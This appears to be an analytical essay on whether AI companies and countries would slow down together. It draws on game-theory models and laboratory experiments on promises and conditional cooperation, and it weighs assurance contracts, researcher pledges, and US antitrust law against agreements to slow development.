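Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. Even if every lab had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

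### Countries and the case for universal racing

Governments might have different interests from companies, since losing a race could mean domination by a foreign power. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause, and racing and winning carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and catastrophe is a loss of C. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the loser gets nothing.

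Each country has one value of C above which it would pause if its rival paused, and another above which it would pause even if its rival raced. I calculated these values from the paper's formulas. In the rows with a leader, the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice.

| Country's position | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
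| Level, W = 1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Level, W = 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Level, W = 1, more uncertainty about who would win | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Leader, W = 1 | Any C | C above 1.4 |
| Follower, W = 1 | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

When neither country is ahead and W is 1, two countries that see catastrophe as five times as bad as winning is good will each pause if the other does, but not otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this assurance game "Trust". If both see catastrophe as less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. If both see it as more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does.

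When one country is ahead and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader expects to win anyway and has little reason to add to the danger, whereas the follower can realistically win only by taking risks. This result is a formal argument for a leader to slow down alone, but it also suggests that others may not do the same.

However, a country that pauses in this model can still build superintelligence first, so a pause is not quite a moratorium. Against an equal rival that races, the pausing country finishes first 18% of the time (first row of the table). If it could never win while pausing, slowing unilaterally would look considerably worse. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the race might continue after one country finishes, and that a governing party facing an election may not pursue its country's long-term interest. Two of the paper's seven authors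 are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, though this does not affect the algebra.

In other models, everyone races. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves that if every player does better by racing whatever the others do, and all would prefer joint restraint, then universal racing is the only equilibrium of a game played once. Computer-checked proofs confirm the theorem. But the racing result depends almost entirely on the first condition, and Dasdan applies the theorem to AI only where the conditions hold. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the loss from a catastrophe can exceed the gain from winning, so the first condition can fail.

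Dasdan also cites an older argument that restraint gets harder as the number of players grows, because each bears only a small share of the harm it causes. This is true of overfishing but only partly true of human extinction, in which each company loses everything whether there are two companies or ten. Adding companies does, however, shrink the effect of one company's restraint on the total risk.

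Even a true prisoner's dilemma can allow cooperation if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose the second payoff table applies in every round, and each company slows as long as the other does but races forever after any betrayal. Cheating gains A 1 point now (5 instead of 4) and loses it 2 points in every later round (2 instead of 4). If A values each round at δ times the one before, it has no incentive to cheat when 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 1/3. This threshold is low, but the threat of later racing doesn't deter a company that expects a secret sprint to give it a permanent, decisive lead, because that company is in effect playing only once.

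### How much danger is enough

Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is a yearly hazard of about 0.01. That is far below the lower cutoff of 0.05 in the worked example of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, so even at this risk, two companies interested only in profit would race and neither would keep to a joint slowdown. The AI Futures Project's scenario, with a 75% risk over 18 months, implies a yearly hazard of about 0.92, far above both cutoffs. People who disagree this much about the danger will disagree about which game the companies are playing, even if they accept the same model.

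Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if companies care about harm to the rest of society. The amount of concern needed is small. Suppose a company with yearly profits of $10 billion counts a disaster as a loss on top of its own lost profits, and this additional loss grows in proportion to those profits. At a hazard of 0.01, with the other numbers unchanged, the company prefers joint pacing to joint racing once the additional loss reaches 40 times its yearly profits, which is $400 billion, or about $50 for each person alive. At 70 times, or a little under $90 a person, a leader would gain by giving up part of its lead to slow down, even if its rival never slowed.

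By this arithmetic, a chief executive who cares even a little about other people can sincerely support slowing together, and one who cares only slightly more has a reason to use up a lead by slowing alone. The model leaves out the argument about careless rivals, which can still be a good reason not to slow alone.

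## Experiments on promises and conditional cooperation

A company that would slow down if its rivals did has to guess whether they will. A rival's announcement that "we will slow if you do" should reassure the company only to the extent that sincere rivals are more likely than bluffers to make it. Suppose the company thinks a rival is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of bluffers would make the announcement, hearing it raises the chance that the rival is sincere from 50% to only 53%. Seeing the rival take an action that 60% of sincere companies but only 10% of bluffers would take raises that chance from 50% to 86%.

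### Aumann's argument and the reply

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate can be worthless even when both sides would gain by keeping it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, retell his example with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other, who has the rabbits to herself, gets 8.

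This is an assurance game, and Artemis should hunt stag if she is at least seven-eighths sure that Calliope will. But even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because her own payoff is then 8 instead of 7. She would therefore promise to hunt stag whatever she planned, so Calliope learns nothing from the promise. Aumann's argument also applies to the assurance game between companies A and B.

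Farrell and Rabin use two tests for whether to believe a promise. A promise is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed then has a reason to keep it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to cooperate fails both tests in a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, it passes the first but fails the second. Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful, but they suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the two hunters cooperate.

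One reason is that people may speak before they have decided what to do. If Artemis has already chosen rabbits, Aumann is right. If she speaks before choosing and thinks Calliope believed her, her best choice is to do what she said.

Farrell and Rabin also discuss two competing firms, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." AI developers have said very similar things to each other. If the firms deal with each other repeatedly and will punish cheating, the offer is self-committing. It isn't self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat would still profit for a while from its rival's cut. It would become self-signalling if the punishment left the cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never tried to cooperate. For AI developers, a broken agreement would have to lead to a more reckless race than the present one.

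### When a costly act is informative

Economists usually trace the theory of costly signals to Michael Spence, who studied how workers could prove their ability by getting an education that less able workers would find too hard. A signal separates sincere speakers from bluffers if sending it in order to be believed is worthwhile for sincere speakers but not for bluffers.

Suppose a company gains 10 if its rivals believe it, whether or not it is sincere. A bluffer loses 12 by delaying, while a sincere company loses only 6 because it values the extra safety. Only the sincere company will delay, so its rivals can treat a delay as evidence of sincerity. If investors then reward any company that delays with a gain of 4, the bluffer's net loss from delaying falls to 8, which is less than the 10 it gains from being believed, so it will delay too. The rise in Anthropic's share price therefore makes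 its November delay harder to interpret.

A signal's usefulness therefore depends on how much harder it is for insincere companies to send than for sincere ones. A very demanding signal can be useless if sincere companies can't send it either. For example, a company with no lead might be sincere and still be unable to delay by six months.

A developer could signal its sincerity more cheaply by depositing $5 billion with a third party, which it would lose if all its main rivals verifiably stopped and it did not. A sincere developer would expect to get the money back, whereas a bluffer would have to stop or lose the deposit if its rivals stopped. But a promise does little to deter bluffing when its condition is unlikely to be met. If the bluffer thinks there is only a 1% chance that its rivals will stop, its expected loss is at most $50 million, which is small for a company of this size.

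### Promises in the laboratory

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's claim on 252 people in Barcelona, almost all students. Each played ten rounds with anonymous, randomly changing partners. In the main version, one player in each pair wrote down an intended move, the other read it, and then both chose. Each player earned 90 points (about 60 US cents) if both cooperated and 70 if both played safe. If only one cooperated, that player earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and the other earned 80.

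The table combines the three versions because their results were very similar. Charness also ran the game without notes, had some senders fix their move before writing the note, and had others play a prisoner's dilemma.

| What the players did | Notes promising cooperation | Promises that were true | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, no notes | None | Not applicable | 16% |
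| Assurance game, note before move | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Assurance game, move before note | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, note before move | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Aumann's prediction was wrong for participants who spoke first. They mostly kept their promises to cooperate, even though anyone planning to play safe would have gained by misleading their partner. They can't simply have felt bound by a written note, because nine out of ten promises in the prisoner's dilemma were false. Partners there weren't fooled, and only 9% of those who received a promise cooperated.

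Aumann's argument fit the results much better when senders had already moved. Two of the six groups still cooperated almost all the time, but two soon stopped almost entirely. This result is awkward for AI developers, who often speak after they have acted. When Altman endorsed pacing on 12 September, OpenAI had been training a significantly more powerful model for two weeks. Unlike Charness's senders, who couldn't change their move, a developer can stop a training run.

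*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997; journal version 2001) reports a much less encouraging result from an experiment in Manchester. Its 160 volunteers played one of two assurance games with and without messages, which both players in a pair sent at the same time by computer to announce their intentions. In one game, a player who played safe earned 800 points whatever the partner did, so had no reason to mislead the partner. In the other, playing safe earned 900 points if the partner cooperated and 700 if not, so a player who planned to play safe had a reason to mislead the partner, as in Aumann's argument.

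When both players in the first game promised to cooperate, both did so in 93% of cases (137 of 148). In the second game, both kept their promises in only 25% of cases (32 of 130), and about half the players broke theirs. Messages raised joint cooperation in the second game from 5.5% to 18.5%. They also raised the share of cases in which one player cooperated while the other played safe, from 27% to 47%, and some players were harmed because they trusted a promise.

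Cooperating is riskier in the second game, where a player needs to be 87.5% sure that their partner will cooperate, compared with 80% in the first. This difference, rather than Aumann's argument, could explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it, because people played the two games almost identically without messages.

Charness then tested the second game's payoffs in Barcelona with his own method, and 89% of promises were kept. The payoffs were the same, so the difference must come from the people or the way they communicated. Perhaps one person's promise on paper is more convincing than two promises typed at once, when each player may suspect the other of typing the obvious thing. Several leaders endorsed pacing within a day of Amodei's September essay, which resembles the exchange of promises in Manchester more than the single note in Barcelona.

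### How people match what others give

These players could only state an intention. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, instead asked 44 students to make conditional commitments. The students played in groups of four, and each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. The experimenters then randomly picked one member of each group and applied that person's table.

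About half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% matched low contributions but gave less once the others gave a lot. The free riders did what a purely selfish player should do in this game, which is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. The conditional cooperators treated it more like an assurance game, presumably because they disliked taking advantage of generous people.

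Most conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others' average. If everyone gave 80% of what the others had given the round before, contributions would fall to about a third of their starting level after five rounds. Cooperation can therefore break down without anyone deciding to cheat. Developers could drift into racing in the same way if each adopted a slightly shorter delay than its rivals.

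These shares can't be applied directly to companies, but they show how easily a condition that requires unanimity can fail. If each of four developers independently had a 30% chance of being a free rider, there would be a 76% chance that at least one was.

### Targets, disasters and unknown thresholds

A slowdown is meant to prevent a disaster, but the game with the pot of tokens doesn't include one. Milinski and colleagues (2008) added one in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. If the group reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability that the students knew in advance. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

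| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Average left per person if all give half | Average left per person if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, failing made sense for a group that cared only about money. At 90% it was a very bad choice, yet half the groups still failed. Fear of a disaster therefore helps, but frightened people can still each leave it to the others to contribute. Whether AI developers resemble the top row or the bottom one depends on both how dangerous they think AI is and how much business they would lose by slowing down.

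These students knew exactly how much they had to give, but nobody knows what level of AI capability would be too dangerous. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effect of not knowing the required amount, using groups of ten. The players first proposed a group target, then each pledged an amount, and then gave whatever they liked. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips to avoid a disaster, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200.

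Groups usually avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold. When they didn't, cooperation collapsed, and players pledged more than they gave. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did much less harm.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose a disaster costs each of ten players €15 and a chip costs €1. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the last chip saves its giver €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. The chip is then worth 15 cents to its giver and €1.50 to the group, so each player would rather keep it but wants the others to give, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

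This is bad news for conditional support, because an AI developer that trains slightly too large a model also adds only a little risk. Agreeing on a rule, such as a 60-day wait, doesn't solve the problem by itself. The groups in the experiment could also agree on targets, but missing a target by a few chips didn't make disaster certain. Government fines for breaking the rule would restore the sharp penalty that made the known threshold work.

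### From students to companies

Some differences between AI companies and students playing for a few euros favor cooperation, and others hinder it. The experimenters gave the students new partners each round so that nobody could build a reputation. The leading developers deal with the same few rivals for years and need recruits and regulators to trust them. Charness thinks reputation may make coordination easier outside the laboratory. He also cites a 1977 experiment by Dawes and colleagues, in which personal communication substantially increased contributions to a common good. Chief executives can meet, but their lawyers may not want them to discuss slowing down.

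In the experiments, the student who made a promise also decided whether to keep it. A company's promise, by contrast, may come from a chief executive whom the board can replace, and lawyers may have softened its wording. Investors who never made the promise will press the company to drop it if a rival pulls ahead. Many people also dislike lying to a partner, but a large organisation can divide that discomfort among so many people that nobody feels it much.

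These experiments differ most from AI development in what players could observe. The students in Barcelona and Manchester learned their partner's move at the end of each round and could be more careful in the next. A developer may not discover for months that a rival kept training, and a real catastrophe may leave no later chance to be more careful.

The percentages are therefore almost useless for predicting what Altman or Amodei would do. The comparisons between games are more useful, because they depend on incentives, and companies probably respond to incentives at least as strongly as students do. If talk hardly helped students in a prisoner's dilemma, it is unlikely to help companies in one. The leaders' statements could matter a lot if the companies are in an assurance game, but the Manchester result is a reason not to rely on them alone.

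### Contracts that bind only when enough people sign

An assurance contract binds each signer only once enough others have signed. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its funding target. Such a contract removes the risk of being the only one to contribute, which is what a conditional supporter fears most.

Suppose four developers can each pause or race, with these made-up payoffs. Zero is what each gets if all four race.

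| Developers that pause | Payoff to each that pauses | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | Not applicable |

A developer that expects the other three to pause gets 6 by joining them and 5 by racing, so it joins. If it expects only two others to pause, it gets 2 by joining and 3 by racing, so it races. All four developers are sincere conditional supporters, but they may all keep racing indefinitely because none can be sure that the other three will pause.

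Suppose the four developers are now offered an enforceable contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. If the other three sign, a developer gets 6 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal cancels the contract and everyone races. If anyone else refuses, the developer's payoff is the same whether or not it signs. Every developer should therefore sign.

An opportunist should sign the contract too. Suppose one developer would get a payoff of 7 by racing while the other three paused. It can't get that payoff by refusing to sign, because the others would then race as well. Its signature doesn't prove that it is sincere, but the others don't need it to be sincere if the contract is enforceable.

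A contract that needs only three signatures is a better test of sincerity. The opportunist now has a reason to refuse, because it gets 7 if the other three sign. A developer with the payoffs in the table would still sign, because it gets 6 rather than 5 if the other three sign, and 2 rather than 0 if exactly two do.

A sincere supporter might still refuse to sign for several reasons, the most important of which is weak enforcement. If nobody can punish cheating, each signer faces the original choice again after signing. With the payoffs in the table, a signer does better by keeping its word only if each of the other three is at least 82% likely to keep theirs, assuming they decide independently. The threshold was 67% for the two companies A and B, so adding signers makes an unenforced promise harder to keep.

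The contract may also leave out the rival that worries the company most, or define a pause in a way that hurts the company more than the others. For example, a cap on large training runs does little harm to a developer that has just finished one. The company's lawyers may warn that competition law forbids signing. Even a willing company may want to wait, because the contract depends on the last signature and whoever signs last therefore has the most bargaining power.

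In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok's *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* proposed a way to overcome people's hesitation to sign. If too few people sign, the organiser pays a bonus to those who did, so signing is better than waiting even for someone who expects the contract to fail. But the bonus would also reward companies that sign without intending to keep their promise, and no philanthropist could offer one that mattered much to a company worth a trillion dollars.

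Some insincere companies would sign even without being paid. If signing brings a company publicity worth $50 million and the pause would cost it $10 billion, signing is profitable as long as the chance that the contract takes effect is below 0.5%. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who sees "zero chance" of a slowdown and thinks Musk would never agree to one. An executive who shares this view can endorse a unanimous pause without expecting to carry it out.

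### Pledges proposed to AI companies and their staff

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a safety test finds dangerous capabilities in a model, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work once notified. They study the danger and take precautions before they resume. Developers don't have to guess whether rivals will stop first, but the scheme gives the leader a reason to test less rigorously, and a developer that is falling behind might welcome a failure that stops everyone.

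The closest thing to an assurance contract is a pledge for individual researchers, which *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed in May 2026. Signers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab also signed. The essay doesn't specify K or N. A website would publish a running total for each lab without naming the lab, and would reveal the signers' names only once the pledge took effect.

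The pledge would require much more of researchers than July's open letter did. Signers could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse. The proposed list of labs includes xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the staff of any one lab could keep the pledge from taking effect by not signing. SpaceXAI was missing from even the July letter, so the pledge would probably never take effect. Researchers who realised this could sign it with as little risk as signing a petition.

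Campaigners have concentrated on chief executives. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, now organises protests under the name Stop the AI Race. At one in March 2026, he told ABC7 News that once everyone had agreed to a conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this" (*SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). According to SFist (2026), the campaign counted Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks at Davos and OpenAI's charter as partial agreement. That reads too much into the charter, because its promise depends on OpenAI trusting the other project.

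In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Sloan (2026) says he joined a second protest on 11 July because he admired its single, achievable demand, that every major lab's chief executive commit to pausing "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Before the march, Trazzi had worded the demand slightly differently, adding "(and China)" to the list of those who had to stop.

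This demand has a flaw that an assurance contract avoids. If all the chief executives made the commitment, each would have to pause only after the others had paused, so they could all keep racing without breaking their word. The campaign could fix this by making each commitment conditional on the others signing rather than pausing, and by adding a start date, so that the last signature would trigger the pause.

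The main American developers signed the White House accord that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*, so getting the signatures is possible. But voluntary safety commitments are much easier to sign than an agreement to stop.

None of the chief executives seems to have made the commitment in the campaign's words. Sloan thought Anthropic's June statement had the same spirit but was "encumbered by a few extra clauses". In one of those clauses, Anthropic promised to help build the verification systems that a slowdown would require. Its work on these systems is a fairly good test of its sincerity, because a company that never wanted to pause would have little reason to make its own condition easier to meet.

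Amodei has since come closer to what the marchers asked for. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on 7 December that Amodei supports a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and that he warns against the United States delaying alone. So when he objected to a pause a week earlier, he may have been objecting mainly to one without China. His rivals still can't infer much from his support, because he may think such a freeze very unlikely. They would learn more if he signed a contract naming the companies, the length of the pause and the inspectors, because it would then be harder for him to decide later that nobody had met his condition.

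## Whether American companies may agree to slow down

A contract between American rivals to slow AI development might be illegal. In September, Amodei asked the US government to permit talks between the labs, because he thought antitrust law was an obstacle. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin safety work without an exemption. Both can be right, because sharing a safety test carries much less legal risk than agreeing to limit the pace of development.

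### Why an agreement to slow down is suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A classic example is an agreement between rivals to produce less, because customers then pay more or get less for their money. Chatbot subscribers arguably get less for their money if four companies agree to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition.

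Courts judge such agreements in two main ways, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Price fixing, dividing up a market and restricting output are usually illegal per se, which means a plaintiff only has to prove that the rivals agreed, and the court won't consider their reasons. For most other agreements, judges apply the rule of reason and weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A joint research project can pass this test if it leads to a better product.

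An agreement on the pace of AI looks like a restriction of output. However, judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement, or when the product couldn't exist without one. Football teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can play a match. AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything, so they would have to rely on judges' inexperience with this type of agreement.

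An agreement to slow down might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court held that judges should consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good. One unnamed antitrust expert polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

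AI developers could defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that it gives customers a better product. This is a good defence if the danger is to customers, such as a model that deceives its owner, but a poor one if the danger is to other people, such as a swarm of agents that attacks strangers. A court might therefore give the least weight to attacks on strangers, even though they are the most serious reason for slowing down.

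### What the companies can already do

A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone. If Anthropic delays a training run, and OpenAI sees this and independently decides to do the same, neither company violates section 1. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough for a lawsuit without facts that suggest an agreement.

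Conditional support for slowing carries more legal risk in the United States than slowing alone, because "We will slow if you do" sounds like an offer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice, can act against an offer even if nobody accepted it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had addressed the company's only rival during a public call with analysts.

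Companies can also slow down together if the law requires it. Courts generally protect rivals that lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The leading developers could jointly draft and campaign for a bill that would make them all wait 60 days before using a new model for research, then obey it if it passed.

### Four ways to coordinate

Sharing safety findings is the least risky form of cooperation. Felstead thinks that exchanging incident reports or testing each other's models is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The main danger is that companies will reveal commercial secrets along with the safety findings. For example, a rival that learns a planned release date can judge how hard it needs to compete.

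This is awkward for conditional supporters, who need to know how fast their rivals are advancing. An evaluator who published each company's rate of progress would probably create less legal risk than one who passed it privately to competitors, though the companies might object even more to publication.

Common standards are somewhat riskier. Suppose developers agree not to release a model until it passes a particular test. This slows only the developers whose models fail, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to such standards. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the same treatment for joint research contracts, and companies that notify the government in advance can limit damages to the actual harm rather than triple that amount.

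The risk is that companies will design a standard to exclude competitors. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert warned of a long history of companies doing this "under color of safety justifications". In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic pipes out of the national electrical code, arguing partly that plastic was a fire hazard. A plastic-pipe maker sued and won. A small AI developer could bring a similar case against a test that only the largest companies could afford.

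A fixed waiting period is harder to classify. An agreement to wait 60 days resembles a safety standard if evaluators need that long to test a model, but it resembles a limit on output if its purpose is to slow the field.

The mutual auditor comes from one version of *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Each developer would sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would test all its frontier models. If an Anthropic model failed, for example, the auditor would notify OpenAI and Google, which would have to pause work on similar models and stop publishing related research.

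The developers would have no contract with one another, but Felstead warns that the scheme could still work like a coordinated limit on output, because if Anthropic failed a test, OpenAI would have to stop developing its own model. The companies would have a respectable argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests were objective and left no room for discretion.

The companies could reduce the risk further by replacing the automatic pause with a duty to run the failed test on their own models. OpenAI would then stop only if its own model was dangerous, as under a common standard. However, OpenAI would continue if the test missed a danger in its model that a longer investigation would have found.

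A direct agreement on pace is the riskiest design. Alaga and Schuett also proposed a version of their scheme in which developers contract with one another to pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk that courts would treat such a contract as a restriction of output. The research act probably wouldn't help, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product.

Europe has already punished companies for agreeing to slow innovation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would have a much better motive, but an American exemption wouldn't protect them from European law.

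| Approach | How a US court would probably judge it | Legal risk | Who would slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company slows alone | No agreement to judge | Very low | That company, and any that choose to follow |
| Sharing safety findings | Rule of reason | Low, if commercial plans stay out of it | Nobody directly |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason | Low to moderate | Developers whose models fail |
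| Mutual auditor | Unclear | Substantial | Every signatory, after one failure |
| Agreement on pace | Quite possibly illegal per se | High | Every signatory |
| A law that requires slowing | No violation | Very low | Every company it covers |

Among the private agreements, the ones that would slow AI most are also the most likely to be illegal.

### What the companies asked for

Anthropic was worried about antitrust law before Amodei's essay. In 2024 it asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination were legal. That December, the Department of Justice and the FTC instead withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors.

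Those guidelines would not have helped much with a slowdown anyway. Their "safety zone" covered joint research only if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. A pact between Anthropic and OpenAI might have qualified if three American rivals stayed out, but a conditional supporter wants those rivals to join.

In September 2026 Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

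The difference matters because the companies can probably already hold most safety conversations legally. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an antitrust lawyer argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Even Hanley and Rao, who called the exemption request a ruse, suggested how to structure safety talks without an exemption. A narrow waiver might reassure nervous lawyers, but the companies would need a broad exemption to agree on pace without legal risk.

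### How Washington answered

The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Sacks, as a presidential adviser, had already accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

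A friendlier administration could not have removed all the legal risk, because state attorneys general and customers can sue even if federal agencies promise not to. Four subscribers sued on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

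The plaintiffs argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They have no leaked emails, but they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

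The case looks weak so far. Musk's "Dario is right" is little evidence of an agreement, and none of the four leaders had said how much his company would slow down. Lehane's remark is better evidence, but the companies could have worked together on safety without discussing the pace of development. The plaintiffs also have to show that they got less for their money, which may be hard because the companies released record-setting models that autumn. But the lawsuit gives executives a reason to say less in public about what they would do if their rivals slowed down, and even a reason not to ask whether a slowdown is legal.

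The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, calls for four layers of control over frontier models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

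The accord resembles a common standard and does not cover the pace of development, so it avoids the part of a slowdown that most needs legal protection. The president's presence would not have provided that protection. In a 1940 case, the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to prop up petrol prices, despite their claim that federal officials had known about and encouraged it.

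In November, most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Their opposition is somewhat surprising because the Chamber represents businesses. One expert thought guidance was safer than a law because agencies can withdraw it more easily if it becomes outdated. That is a drawback for a company considering a long pause, since the guidance could be withdrawn before the pause ends.

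### How much the law explains

Antitrust law is a good explanation for why the companies have not signed a contract to slow down. The most important problem may be enforcement, since an assurance contract needs an enforcer and an American court won't enforce an illegal agreement. If OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and OpenAI secretly kept training, Anthropic could not sue for breach of contract.

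The threat of damages is a less convincing explanation. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a jury decides that an illegal slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5% less. Their loss would be $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI loses that much in about 15 days. Executives can also go to prison for antitrust crimes, but prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret cartels. An executive who really believed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone would presumably risk a lawsuit to reduce that chance.

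The law also can't explain why companies with a lead don't slow down alone. Anthropic delayed its training run in November without an exemption, and Google could have done the same. Nor does the law stop the companies from adopting common safety tests or jointly lobbying for a mandatory waiting period.

Antitrust law also came up surprisingly late as a reason for not slowing down. At Davos in January, Amodei blamed China and was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if they were the only competitors. He didn't mention that a private deal between the two to slow down would have been suspect under antitrust law. He may not have been thinking about the legal details, but he would probably have mentioned the law if it had been the main obstacle.

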